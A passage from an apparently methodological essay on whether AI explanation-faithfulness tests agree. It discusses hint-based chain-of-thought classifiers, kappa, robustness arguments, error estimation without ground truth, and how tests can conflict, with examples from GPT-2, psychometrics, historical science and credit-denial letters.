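- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", passed 74.4% of the traces.
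- A pipeline that used the same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on any trace without a match, passed 82.6%.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose task was to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, passed 69.7%.

The figure for the text patterns is doubtful. It matches Young's results for the 12 models, but the results for the five kinds of hint imply about 82%. Agreement between the patterns and the pipeline would mean little anyway, because one is the first stage of the other. Young reports kappas only for the pipeline and Sonnet:

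| Hint | Passed by pipeline | Passed by Sonnet | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 0.28 |

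For the professor's opinion, the pipeline failed only 56 traces, and Sonnet failed 54 of them, where chance would give about 26. Kappa was still only 0.06, because Sonnet failed another 883 traces. With pass rates so far apart, about 0.06 was the highest kappa possible, however well the two classifiers agreed on which traces were worst. For grading code, where kappa was highest, Sonnet failed only 318 of the 548 traces that the pipeline failed. Kappa counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, so researchers should publish the four counts used to calculate it, as Young did.

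Young attributes the difference in strictness to what each classifier looks for, rather than to error. In one typical trace, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the chemistry and reaches the answer the professor suggested. The text patterns pass this trace because it mentions the suggestion, while Sonnet fails it because the model doesn't give the suggestion as a reason for its answer. Some of the difference could still be error, and running Sonnet twice on the same traces would show how often its verdicts change.

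The two classifiers' rankings of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.67. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

Two tests may agree because both respond to something other than faithfulness. Suppose they correlate with each other at 0.40, and each correlates with the length of the explanation at 0.60. The partial correlation estimates how strongly the tests would be related among explanations of the same length:

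(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

Length accounted for almost all of the agreement. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer was correct, researchers can calculate kappa separately for right and wrong answers. But correcting for a property can also remove some of what the tests are supposed to detect. Longer explanations, for example, may be more faithful because they leave less out.

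Something similar may have affected Tomsett and colleagues' results. The correlation between their highest-first and lowest-first scores was positive for every method and reached 0.77 for one. A high score is good on the first test and bad on the second, so if the researchers correlated the raw scores, an attribution that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. This is probably because the network is easier to disturb on some images, which raises both scores regardless of the attribution.

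*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) presents a general way to look for such problems in psychological tests. Convergent validity requires different methods of measuring the same property to agree. Discriminant validity requires that a test not correlate too highly with tests of other properties. To check both, researchers measure at least two properties ("traits") with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

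One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who measured several traits through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Here are two of the traits, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (words) | Honesty (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
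| Courtesy (words) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (words) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- The correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait should be well above zero. Here they are only 0.13 and 0.12. The reliabilities would allow 0.48 and 0.55, so random error is not the main problem.
- They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.14 and 0.06 here.
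- They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here those are 0.74 and 0.27, perhaps because children rated the classmates they liked as both courteous and honest.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Checking this takes at least three traits.

Language models that act as judges can respond to a different quality from the one they are supposed to rate. Xiao and colleagues examined a GPT-4-based score for the coherence of summaries. It correlated at 0.65 with experts' ratings of coherence, but at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency. A judge of faithfulness might likewise respond to how well an explanation reads, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

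Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible (validity). Early answering and adding mistakes are similar methods, so their close agreement in the Comparative Consistency Bank is nearer to reliability than to validity.

### The matrix applied to faithfulness

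Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, used the matrix on tests of explanations that identify a concept, such as compass directions, with a pattern in a language model's internal values. For faithfulness, they used seven tests, which slightly strengthened the pattern or removed it and measured the effect on the output in up to four ways after each change. For readability, they mainly measured the similarity in meaning among the words most strongly linked to the pattern. They applied the tests to 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

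Four tests, one of faithfulness and three of readability, had a reliability below 0.9 and were excluded. The remaining faithfulness tests correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and with the remaining readability tests at 0.0 to 0.3. Results were similar in other layers of the model and in GPT-2. Because the unreliable tests were excluded, random error can explain little of the gap between 0.5 and perfect agreement.

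Li and colleagues take these results as support for both kinds of validity, but the support is limited. The faithfulness tests all work in a similar way, by altering the model's internal values and measuring the effect, and those that shared a way of doing either step agreed more closely than the rest. None of these procedures also measured readability, so the low correlations between the faithfulness and readability tests could come from the difference in procedure as much as from the difference between the two properties. A fuller matrix would include a method that scores both properties, such as a language-model judge.

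In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the correlations in the original matrix also include random error, and that the matrix provides no statistical tests of whether one group of correlations is higher than another. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, which lets researchers estimate the correlations without the random error and test the differences between them.

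They also note that the line between a trait and a method is often unclear, as Campbell and Fiske acknowledged. For example, the kappa of 0.06 for Young's classifiers is a failure of convergent validity if mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason are two methods of measuring one property. If they are two properties, there was no reason to expect a high kappa.

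## When is agreement between imperfect tests evidence?

Two bad tests can agree as closely as two good ones, so even a high kappa doesn't show that the explanations both tests pass are faithful. People usually trust agreement because tests with unrelated faults would rarely make the same mistakes. If such tests agree, they are probably responding to something real.

### The argument from robustness

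Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it all lead to it. He treats Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity as one form of robustness. Philosophers' favourite example is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). Perrin compared several very different ways of measuring the number and found that their results matched, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

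Wimsatt supports the argument by calculating that if *m* methods fail independently, each with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p*^*m*. Three such methods that each fail 30% of the time will all fail together only 2.7% of the time. Adding steps to a single line of reasoning makes it less reliable, because the conclusion needs every step to hold. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable give a conclusion that is only about 60% reliable. A faithfulness test usually depends on several assumptions that must all hold, for example that an edit kept the meaning of the text and that a judge read the explanation correctly. Using several tests is therefore attractive, provided they don't all depend on the same assumptions.

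### Three tests that are each right 70% of the time

The probability that an explanation is unfaithful after passing all three tests depends on more than the 2.7% in Wimsatt's calculation. It also depends on how many explanations are faithful to begin with and how often faithful ones pass all three tests.

Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful. Three tests each pass 70% of the faithful explanations and fail 70% of the unfaithful ones. A pass on one test raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 70%. The effect of three passes depends on how the tests' errors are related:

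| Errors | Faithful explanations that pass all three | Unfaithful explanations that pass all three | Probability that an explanation with three passes is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| Shared half the time | 52.2% | 16.4% | 76% |
| Always shared | 70% | 30% | 70% |

"Shared half the time" means that for half of the explanations, one random draw determines whether all three tests are right or all three are wrong. For the other half, each test gets a separate draw.

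When the tests' errors are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a faithful explanation passes divided by the probability that an unfaithful one does. Here the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so three passes raise even odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. When the errors are always shared, the second and third tests give the same result as the first, so they add no evidence.

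Adding more tests does not solve the problem if they share errors half the time. A fourth pass would slightly lower the probability that the explanation is faithful, to 75%, and ten out of ten would leave it at 71%. Ten independent tests that are each right 70% of the time would very rarely all agree, so agreement among all ten almost certainly comes from the shared draw, which is right only 70% of the time.

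Imperfect tests can agree too much. If three independent tests are each right about 70% of the time, they should give a unanimous verdict on about 37% of explanations. If researchers have good reason to trust that 70% estimate but find unanimous verdicts on 68% of explanations, they should suspect that the tests share errors.

### Different procedures with the same errors

The 93% in the table holds only if the tests are conditionally independent. Among faithful explanations, passing one test must not change the probability of passing another, and the same must be true among unfaithful explanations. If the tests work, their results should still correlate across all explanations taken together, because faithful explanations will tend to pass every test.

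Scientists who make robustness arguments usually argue instead that their methods use different materials, assumptions or theories, which Stegenga and Menon call ontic independence. Even this can be hard to establish. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both light and electron microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. Most biologists now think that preparing the samples created it, and the apparently different methods shared a preparation technique.

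A conclusion can be true even when the tests supporting it share errors. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty had six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six came from the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The critics were right that the results were not six separate pieces of evidence, but the substance was DNA.

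Errors can also come from assumptions that researchers don't notice they share. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Yet when the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection had strong effects. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model had at least three of these assumptions, and five models had all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a common prejudice against it doesn't explain the pattern.

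This case differs from faithfulness testing because the models were derivations, not experiments. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that agreement among derivations can't confirm anything about the world without a further link to observations. Faithfulness tests do use observations of an AI model's behaviour, but reaching a verdict from them still requires assumptions, which different tests can share.

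Ontic independence isn't enough either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Both figures are 40% for the other suspects. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The hair and blood analyses have nothing important in common, but the clues are still dependent because of how hair color and blood type are distributed among the suspects.

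Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but explanations can create dependence between tests in a similar way. A refusal letter that cites almost every entry on the loan application tends to pass both the sufficiency test and the counterfactual-edit test. The tests use different procedures, but both pass long explanations too easily.

### What the faithfulness tests share

Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does no harm if it is very well established. Every faithfulness test assumes that the computer runs the model correctly, and nobody needs to worry about that. The assumptions behind the following errors are much more doubtful:

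| Shared source of error | Tests that share it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural inputs | Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, redaction, counterfactual edits, CC-SHAP | The model reacts to damaged text, not to the particular words that changed |
| Helper models and judges | Adding mistakes, paraphrasing, hint tests, some simulatability tests | One helper's poor edits, or one judge's misreadings, affect several tests |
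| Answers that change too rarely or too easily | Early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes, paraphrasing, biasing features | The tests measure the stability of the answer |
| Reliance on outputs | Nearly all of them | Two processes that produce the same outputs get the same verdict |

Unnatural inputs might explain some of the weak correlation between CC-SHAP and the counterfactual-edit test. CC-SHAP hides parts of the input, and Parcalabescu and Frank's version of the counterfactual-edit test inserts words at random, which can produce sentences such as "Lobsters live in the centrifugal mountains". A model that handles strange text badly could do badly on both tests.

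Reliance on outputs is harder to avoid. Parcalabescu and Frank compare a tester to a police officer who has only a suspect's statements to go on and may need many hours to find a contradiction. They also give the example of systems trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Researchers took time to notice that such a system could often give the right answer from the conclusion alone. The flaw didn't show when they supplied both sentences, so any number of tests that did this would have missed it in the same way.

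Researchers can also make tests dependent on each other. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites the philosopher William Bechtel's argument that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence. If designers adjusted a new faithfulness test until its scores matched those of an older test, the match would show only that the adjustment had worked.

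Some pairs of tests share fewer faults than others. Normalized simulatability gain, Mayne and colleagues' measure of how much explanations help to predict a model's answers, uses realistic inputs and doesn't edit the explanation. It can go wrong when two features of the data usually change together. Unlearning edits the model's parameters and can go wrong when the retraining damages more than its target. There is no obvious reason for these errors to coincide, so agreement between the two tests would be stronger evidence than agreement between early answering and filler tokens. However, both tests rely on the model's answers. Normalized simulatability gain also scores a set of explanations, while unlearning can judge a single chain of thought, so researchers would have to compare the two on whole sets.

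### One fact about GPT-2 behind 25 scores

GPT-2's scores in the Comparative Consistency Bank are an extreme case of shared error. The ranges below cover all five tasks:

| Test | A chain passes if the answer | GPT-2's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Changes | 0% |
| Filler tokens | Changes | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | Changes | 0–1% |
| Paraphrasing | Stays the same | 98–100% |
| Biasing features | Stays the same | 99–100% |

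GPT-2's answer almost never changes when somebody alters its chain of thought or suggests an answer, and this is enough to explain all 25 scores from these five tests on five tasks. The first three tests all give the result "unfaithful", while the last two both give "faithful". Since the same fact can explain every score, the agreement within each group is no stronger evidence than a single test.

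An explanation can pass a faithfulness test without giving any reason for the model's answer, as one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples shows. GPT-2 had to say whether it is against common sense that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. Its chain of thought consisted of questions about what the problem was, what the solution was, and what the solution to the problem was. It then chose the ocean. When the researchers added a remark that the answer was probably the other statement, GPT-2 wrote the same chain and gave the same answer, so the chain passed the biasing-features test.

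The three verdicts of "unfaithful" are probably correct for a chain like this, which has no visible connection with the answer. But as in the DNA case, the evidence for a correct conclusion can be weaker than it seems. Once we know that a GPT-2 chain failed early answering, we learn almost nothing new from its failures on the other two corruption tests.

Inserting a word into the question can change GPT-2's answer, although changes to its chain of thought do not. GPT-2's pass rate on the counterfactual-edit test ranged from 35% to 91% across tasks. An explanation fails that test only if an inserted word changed the answer, so insertions must have changed the answer for at least 9% of the questions on one task and at least 65% on another. In the lobster example, GPT-2 switched its answer when the word "fat" was inserted. Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that GPT-2 is insensitive to the tests'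 insertions is too broad.

CC-SHAP avoids this fault because it doesn't depend on whether edits change the answer, but it may have others. Parcalabescu and Frank count its ability to work on weak models as an advantage. Yet on the common-sense task, where the three corruption tests ranked GPT-2's chains of thought lowest, CC-SHAP gave them an average of 0.35, the highest for any model on any task in the bank. The empty chain about lobsters scored 0.425.

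Stronger models change their answers more often, so their scores are not this extreme. But even a strong model may change its answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones. If so, verdicts that all depend on a change of answer will be correlated across questions, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

### Estimating error rates without ground truth

The 70% accuracy in the three-test example was an assumption. Surprisingly, researchers can sometimes estimate a test's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for clinicians who had assessed the same patients and sometimes disagreed. For faithfulness tests, it would work like this:

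1. Make a first guess about which explanations are faithful, for example by majority vote among the tests.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each test's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each explanation is faithful, so that the more accurate tests count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Three pass/fail tests are enough, in principle, to estimate seven unknowns: the share of explanations that are faithful and, for each test, the share of faithful explanations it passes and the share of unfaithful ones it fails. The tests have eight possible combinations of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, only seven are free to vary. These seven frequencies give seven equations, which can determine the seven unknowns.

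A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose we already know that half of the explanations are faithful and that all three tests are equally accurate, with the same accuracy *a* on faithful and unfaithful explanations. If their errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two tests agree on 580 of 1,000 explanations, the equation has two solutions, *a* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, because tests that are usually wrong would agree as often as tests that are usually right. To choose 0.7, researchers have to assume that the tests do better than chance.

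All of this depends on conditional independence. Suppose the tests are still right 70% of the time but share their errors half the time. Two tests will now agree on 790 of 1,000 explanations. A researcher who assumes independence will calculate that each test is right 88% of the time and that an explanation that passes all three is more than 99% likely to be faithful, when the true figure is 76%. She can't detect the error from the data, because independent tests with 88% accuracy would produce the eight possible pass/fail combinations with the same frequencies.

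A fourth test can help reveal shared errors. Four tests give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to check the assumption that the tests err independently. Independent tests with 88% accuracy should split two against two on about 66 of 1,000 explanations, while the tests with shared errors would do so on about 132. But allowing for any possible dependence between two tests adds two unknowns, one for faithful explanations and one for unfaithful ones. Four tests form six pairs, so this adds 12 unknowns, and the 15 frequencies can't determine all 21. Researchers therefore need outside reasons for thinking that particular pairs do not share errors.

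Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates without ground truth if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population gives three free frequencies, which makes six in total for six unknowns, the disease rate in each population and the two error rates of each test. For faithfulness, the populations could be explanations from two models, one of which explains itself faithfully more often. But the method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. That would be a bad assumption for GPT-2 and a stronger model, because the paraphrasing test passes almost every GPT-2 chain, including the empty ones.

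These methods look for a hidden division of the cases into two groups that best accounts for the pattern of agreement, and the researcher then labels the groups "diseased" and "healthy". Doctors usually have good reason to think that the disease divides their patients this way. If researchers applied the method to the early-answering, adding-mistakes and filler-token tests, the hidden division might well be between answers that change easily and answers that do not. The calculation would then give precise error rates for detecting easily changed answers, even if the researcher labeled the groups "faithful" and "unfaithful".

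Researchers cannot easily establish conditional independence empirically here either. To check it directly, they would have to sort explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones, which requires the missing ground truth, and see whether the tests' errors coincide within each group. Stegenga and Menon make the same complaint about robustness arguments in general, that scientists can rarely know whether the required probabilities hold.

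### Regnault's thermometers

Nineteenth-century physicists faced a similar problem with temperature, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows how far a fluid has expanded, so it is accurate only if the fluid expands evenly as the temperature rises. To check this, physicists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

Course slides from NYU reproduce a comparison from Chang's book of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0°C and 100°C at the ends of the scale, but when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C.

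The French physicist Victor Regnault judged each thermometer fluid by comparing thermometers that used it but differed in details of construction that should not have mattered. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. One place cannot have two temperatures at once, so when two mercury thermometers differed by 5°C, at least one had to be wrong. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air without knowing any true temperature.

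Researchers can check faithfulness tests in the same way, by changing one part of a test and seeing whether the verdicts change. They can run the paraphrasing test with two helper models, the hint test with two judges, or a deletion test with two kinds of replacement text. If the verdicts differ and the choice wasn't supposed to matter, at least one version of the test must be wrong. Several tests already seem to fail this check, because their results depend heavily on the judge or the replacement.

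The analogy gives less support for trusting a test because its results agree. Mapping Ignorance notes that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but did not prove it was correct. Thermometers stuck at 20°C would also agree perfectly with each other. Paraphrasing on GPT-2 is close to this case, since a model that ignores its chain of thought will pass whichever helper model writes the paraphrases. A useful test has to respond to differences between explanations as well as give consistent results.

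Regnault also had help that faithfulness researchers lack. The scales of his thermometers all had to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. Physicists also had rough independent evidence, because anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, whereas a person who finds an explanation convincing has learned only that it is plausible. Later in the century, Lord Kelvin defined temperature in terms of heat and work, which gave physicists a theoretical standard for correcting gas thermometers. Regnault could safely assume that each place had one temperature, but an explanation may not have a single degree of faithfulness if different tests interpret its claim differently.

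Regnault's method is therefore best suited to ruling tests out. This is still useful in a field with many tests and no ground truth, because it doesn't assume that the tests' errors are conditionally independent. If two versions of one test give incompatible results, at least one is wrong, however their errors are related.

### What to do when the tests conflict

Robustness arguments start from agreement between methods, which Stegenga objects is rare in science. He thinks we overestimate how often methods agree because histories of science concentrate on successes, where agreement is easy to see in hindsight. When methods conflict, he writes, robustness is "worse than useless", because the problem comes from having several methods.

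Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed that it spreads only by close contact, because outbreaks had not followed the pattern of airborne diseases and staff rarely caught it except from patients they had cared for closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, citing animal studies, mathematical models and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. Stegenga complains that British guidelines appealed to the "balance of evidence" without specifying how to weigh one kind of evidence against another.

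Stegenga distinguishes this kind of inconsistency from incongruity, where results take such different forms that it is hard to tell whether they conflict. Faithfulness tests have both problems. A pass on the hint test contradicts a fail on the filler-token test, at least if both test the same claim. But a CC-SHAP score of 0.08 for one explanation and a simulatability gain of 35% for a whole set have no common scale, so researchers need further assumptions to compare them.

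One reply to Stegenga is that probability theory can combine conflicting results. Suppose an explanation passes two tests that are each right 70% of the time and fails a third. If the third test is also right 70% of the time, one of the passes cancels the fail, and the probability that the explanation is faithful is 70%. If the third test is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 38%. If the two tests it passed also always err together, it falls to 21%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the error rates and the dependence between tests, and researchers do not know either. Conflicting results can be combined in principle, but Stegenga's point still holds for anyone who has only a list of passes and fails.

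Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, answers Stegenga with examples from clinical research and defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. On this view, conflicting results give scientists a reason to keep working until they can explain the conflict. Wimsatt had already asked scientists to look for results that stay the same across methods, to analyse and explain cases where results differ, and to use those cases to recalibrate their instruments.

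Staley (2004) offers a different defence in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*. He distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, meaning how well a claim about the evidence would hold up if an assumption behind it turned out to be false. A second test can make a verdict more secure even if it adds little strength. Suppose an explanation passes an unlearning test, and researchers later discover that the retraining damaged far more of the model than they thought. A good score on a simulatability test would still give them some reason to trust the explanation.

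Stegenga concedes that discordance is not a conclusive argument against robustness and that getting more kinds of evidence is sensible advice. His objection is stronger for people who must act now. A research team with conflicting results can spend a year finding out which test is at fault. But a bank that has two passes and a fail, and must send a refusal letter this week, isn't helped by knowing that agreement would have been reassuring.

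## What does it mean when the tests disagree?

A bank whose refusal letter gets two passes and a fail may assume that at least one of the three tests has made a mistake, but they could all be right. Suppose a model gives its answer a score that depends on which of three features are present:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1.0 |
| a | 0.6 |
| b | 0.2 |
| a and c | 0.7 |
| b and c | 0.9 |

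One explanation cites a, and another cites b. Keeping only a lowers the score by 0.4, while keeping only b lowers it by 0.8, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. Removing a lowers the score by 0.1, while removing b lowers it by 0.3, so the second explanation does better on comprehensiveness.

Both results are correct. The scores are exact, and we can assume the model handles every combination of features equally well. Feature a has a large effect by itself but adds little when b and c are both present. Feature b has little effect by itself but a large one together with c. The claim "the model relied on a" is roughly true if it means a was enough for the answer, but roughly false if it means a was necessary for it.

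Shanklin and colleagues prove that three tests can conflict in this way at once. They construct a model with four features and a top score of 20, and compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
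| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution in the top row gives the exact drop in score from removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But with only the attribution's two highest-ranked features, the model scores just 1 out of 20. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Three sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why tests might disagree:

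- Their designers have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness or privacy. One might hold that the model's internal computation must run through the explanation, and another that removing the cited features must lower the score.
- Their designers share a concept but specify it differently. They agree that an explanation must make a true claim about the model, but not on what the claim is or which inputs it covers.
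- Their designers agree on exactly what to measure, but their procedures make different errors. They might, for example, approximate the same set of altered inputs in different ways.

How to resolve a disagreement between tests depends on its cause. If the tests use different concepts of faithfulness, resolving it takes philosophical argument. If they specify the same concept differently, the choice depends on which specification suits the explanation's use. Reliability checks and correlations between tests can settle a disagreement only if it comes from measurement error.

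Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement is about specification. To show this, they rewrite eight existing tests in a single form:

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for the three choices that specify its claim: the altered inputs (ν), how far the model's response to each one supports the explanation (ℓ), and how the test combines the results (A). Five of the eight tests look like this:

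| Test | Altered inputs | What supports the explanation | How the test combines results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the cited features | A fall in the score | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The cited features alone | A score that stays high | Single comparison |
| Prediction gap on important features | The input with noise added to the top-ranked features | A change in either direction | Average |
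| Explanation infidelity | A chosen range of alterations | A change close to the one the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | Larger falls for features with larger attributions | Correlation |

The table makes small differences between the tests easy to find. Suppose altering the top-ranked feature raises the model's score by 0.2. The prediction gap counts this rise in the explanation's favour because the feature affected the score, but comprehensiveness counts it against the explanation.

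The rewritten tests rank every pair of explanations as the originals do. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests differ in the quantity they define, not in how accurately they measure it. They also argue that the tests share a concept of faithfulness, because each one checks a claim against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

Neither step is fully convincing. The exact formulas for what a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer compute would differ, but both instruments are meant to measure the same temperature. Likewise, we can know exactly what a test calculates without knowing what its designer hoped to learn from it. Shanklin and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that certain choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could count as either specification or measurement.

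The eight tests share a concept of faithfulness partly because the framework admits only tests that judge a model by its scores on different inputs. Somebody who agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness concerns the model's reasoning process could object that none of the tests measures faithfulness. The points model and the lookup table that makes the same decisions would get identical results on all eight. The framework therefore leaves out this disagreement about what faithfulness means.

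Their other argument is better, and it doesn't depend on the framework. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and attributions and rationales don't make one. A rationale could mean that the model needed the cited features or that they were enough. An attribution could predict how much the score will change, rank the features, or just pick out the top few. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle which of these it means, so designers have to decide, and they have made different choices.

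### When a test is simply defective

Work on graph neural networks shows why a test can be bad even if it correctly measures some claim. The input to such a network is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation picks out the part of the graph that mattered.

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fit seven faithfulness tests for explanations of graph neural networks into one template. The tests differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change in the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and inputs, choosing different alterations can change an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other.

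In an experiment with three networks, changing the alterations also changed which network's explanations ranked first. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the change in order could be chance. In one comparison, the leading network's score went from 85 to 86 while its rival's went from 83 to 88, but scores varied by 3 to 6 points across five training runs.

So far this fits the view that the tests have different specifications, but Azzolin and colleagues also find a fault in three of the tests, which are supposed to measure whether the network needed the parts of the graph that an explanation cites. In a long line of nodes, for example, suppose that only the nearest neighbour can affect the prediction for the end node. One explanation cites the edge to that neighbour, and another cites every edge in the line. Deleting the edges cited by either explanation cuts the end node off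 from its neighbour, so both explanations get the same score, however many irrelevant edges the longer one contains.

They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. A padded explanation then does worse, because many of the deleted edges do not matter. They compared explanations made from the top 30% of edges with those made from the top 90%. One of the faulty tests scored the two sets 18 and 21, while the corrected test scored them 54 and 34.

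The faulty tests do correctly measure a weaker claim, that something in the explanation mattered. They are still defective for anyone who wants an explanation to separate relevant edges from irrelevant ones, which Azzolin and colleagues take to be the purpose of explanations. Any defective test correctly measures something, so a designer defending a test's specification has to show that somebody would use the explanation to make the claim the test measures.

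The strictest specification of faithfulness can produce useless explanations. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes within it always do. They prove that when a certain class of network classifies a whole graph, only the entire graph is a strictly faithful explanation. That explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so the user learns nothing from it.

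### What a refusal letter claims

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit-denial notices to show how a setting can narrow the choice of specification. Nair and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose the reasons in such a notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related entries into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
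2. Choose an approved profile as a reference.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. Each factor's share is its average effect when the factors switch from the reference values to the applicant's values, taken over every possible order.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this method for producing explanations always picks the notice that would score highest on a test of explanations, a particular version of faithfulness correlation. The method therefore relies on a view of what makes something a principal reason, and they examine two parts of that view.

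How many points an applicant loses on an entry depends on the reference she is compared with. The rejected applicant's income earned her 3 points fewer than the average approved applicant, but 20 fewer than somebody in the highest band. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approved her, and Congress also wanted notices to teach people where they fell short. The rule's official commentary lists comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark as one acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their own illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every entry.

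The same commentary accepts this choice, but it also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants and does not require lenders to use any particular method.

The setting is less helpful when factors work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the applicant's record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

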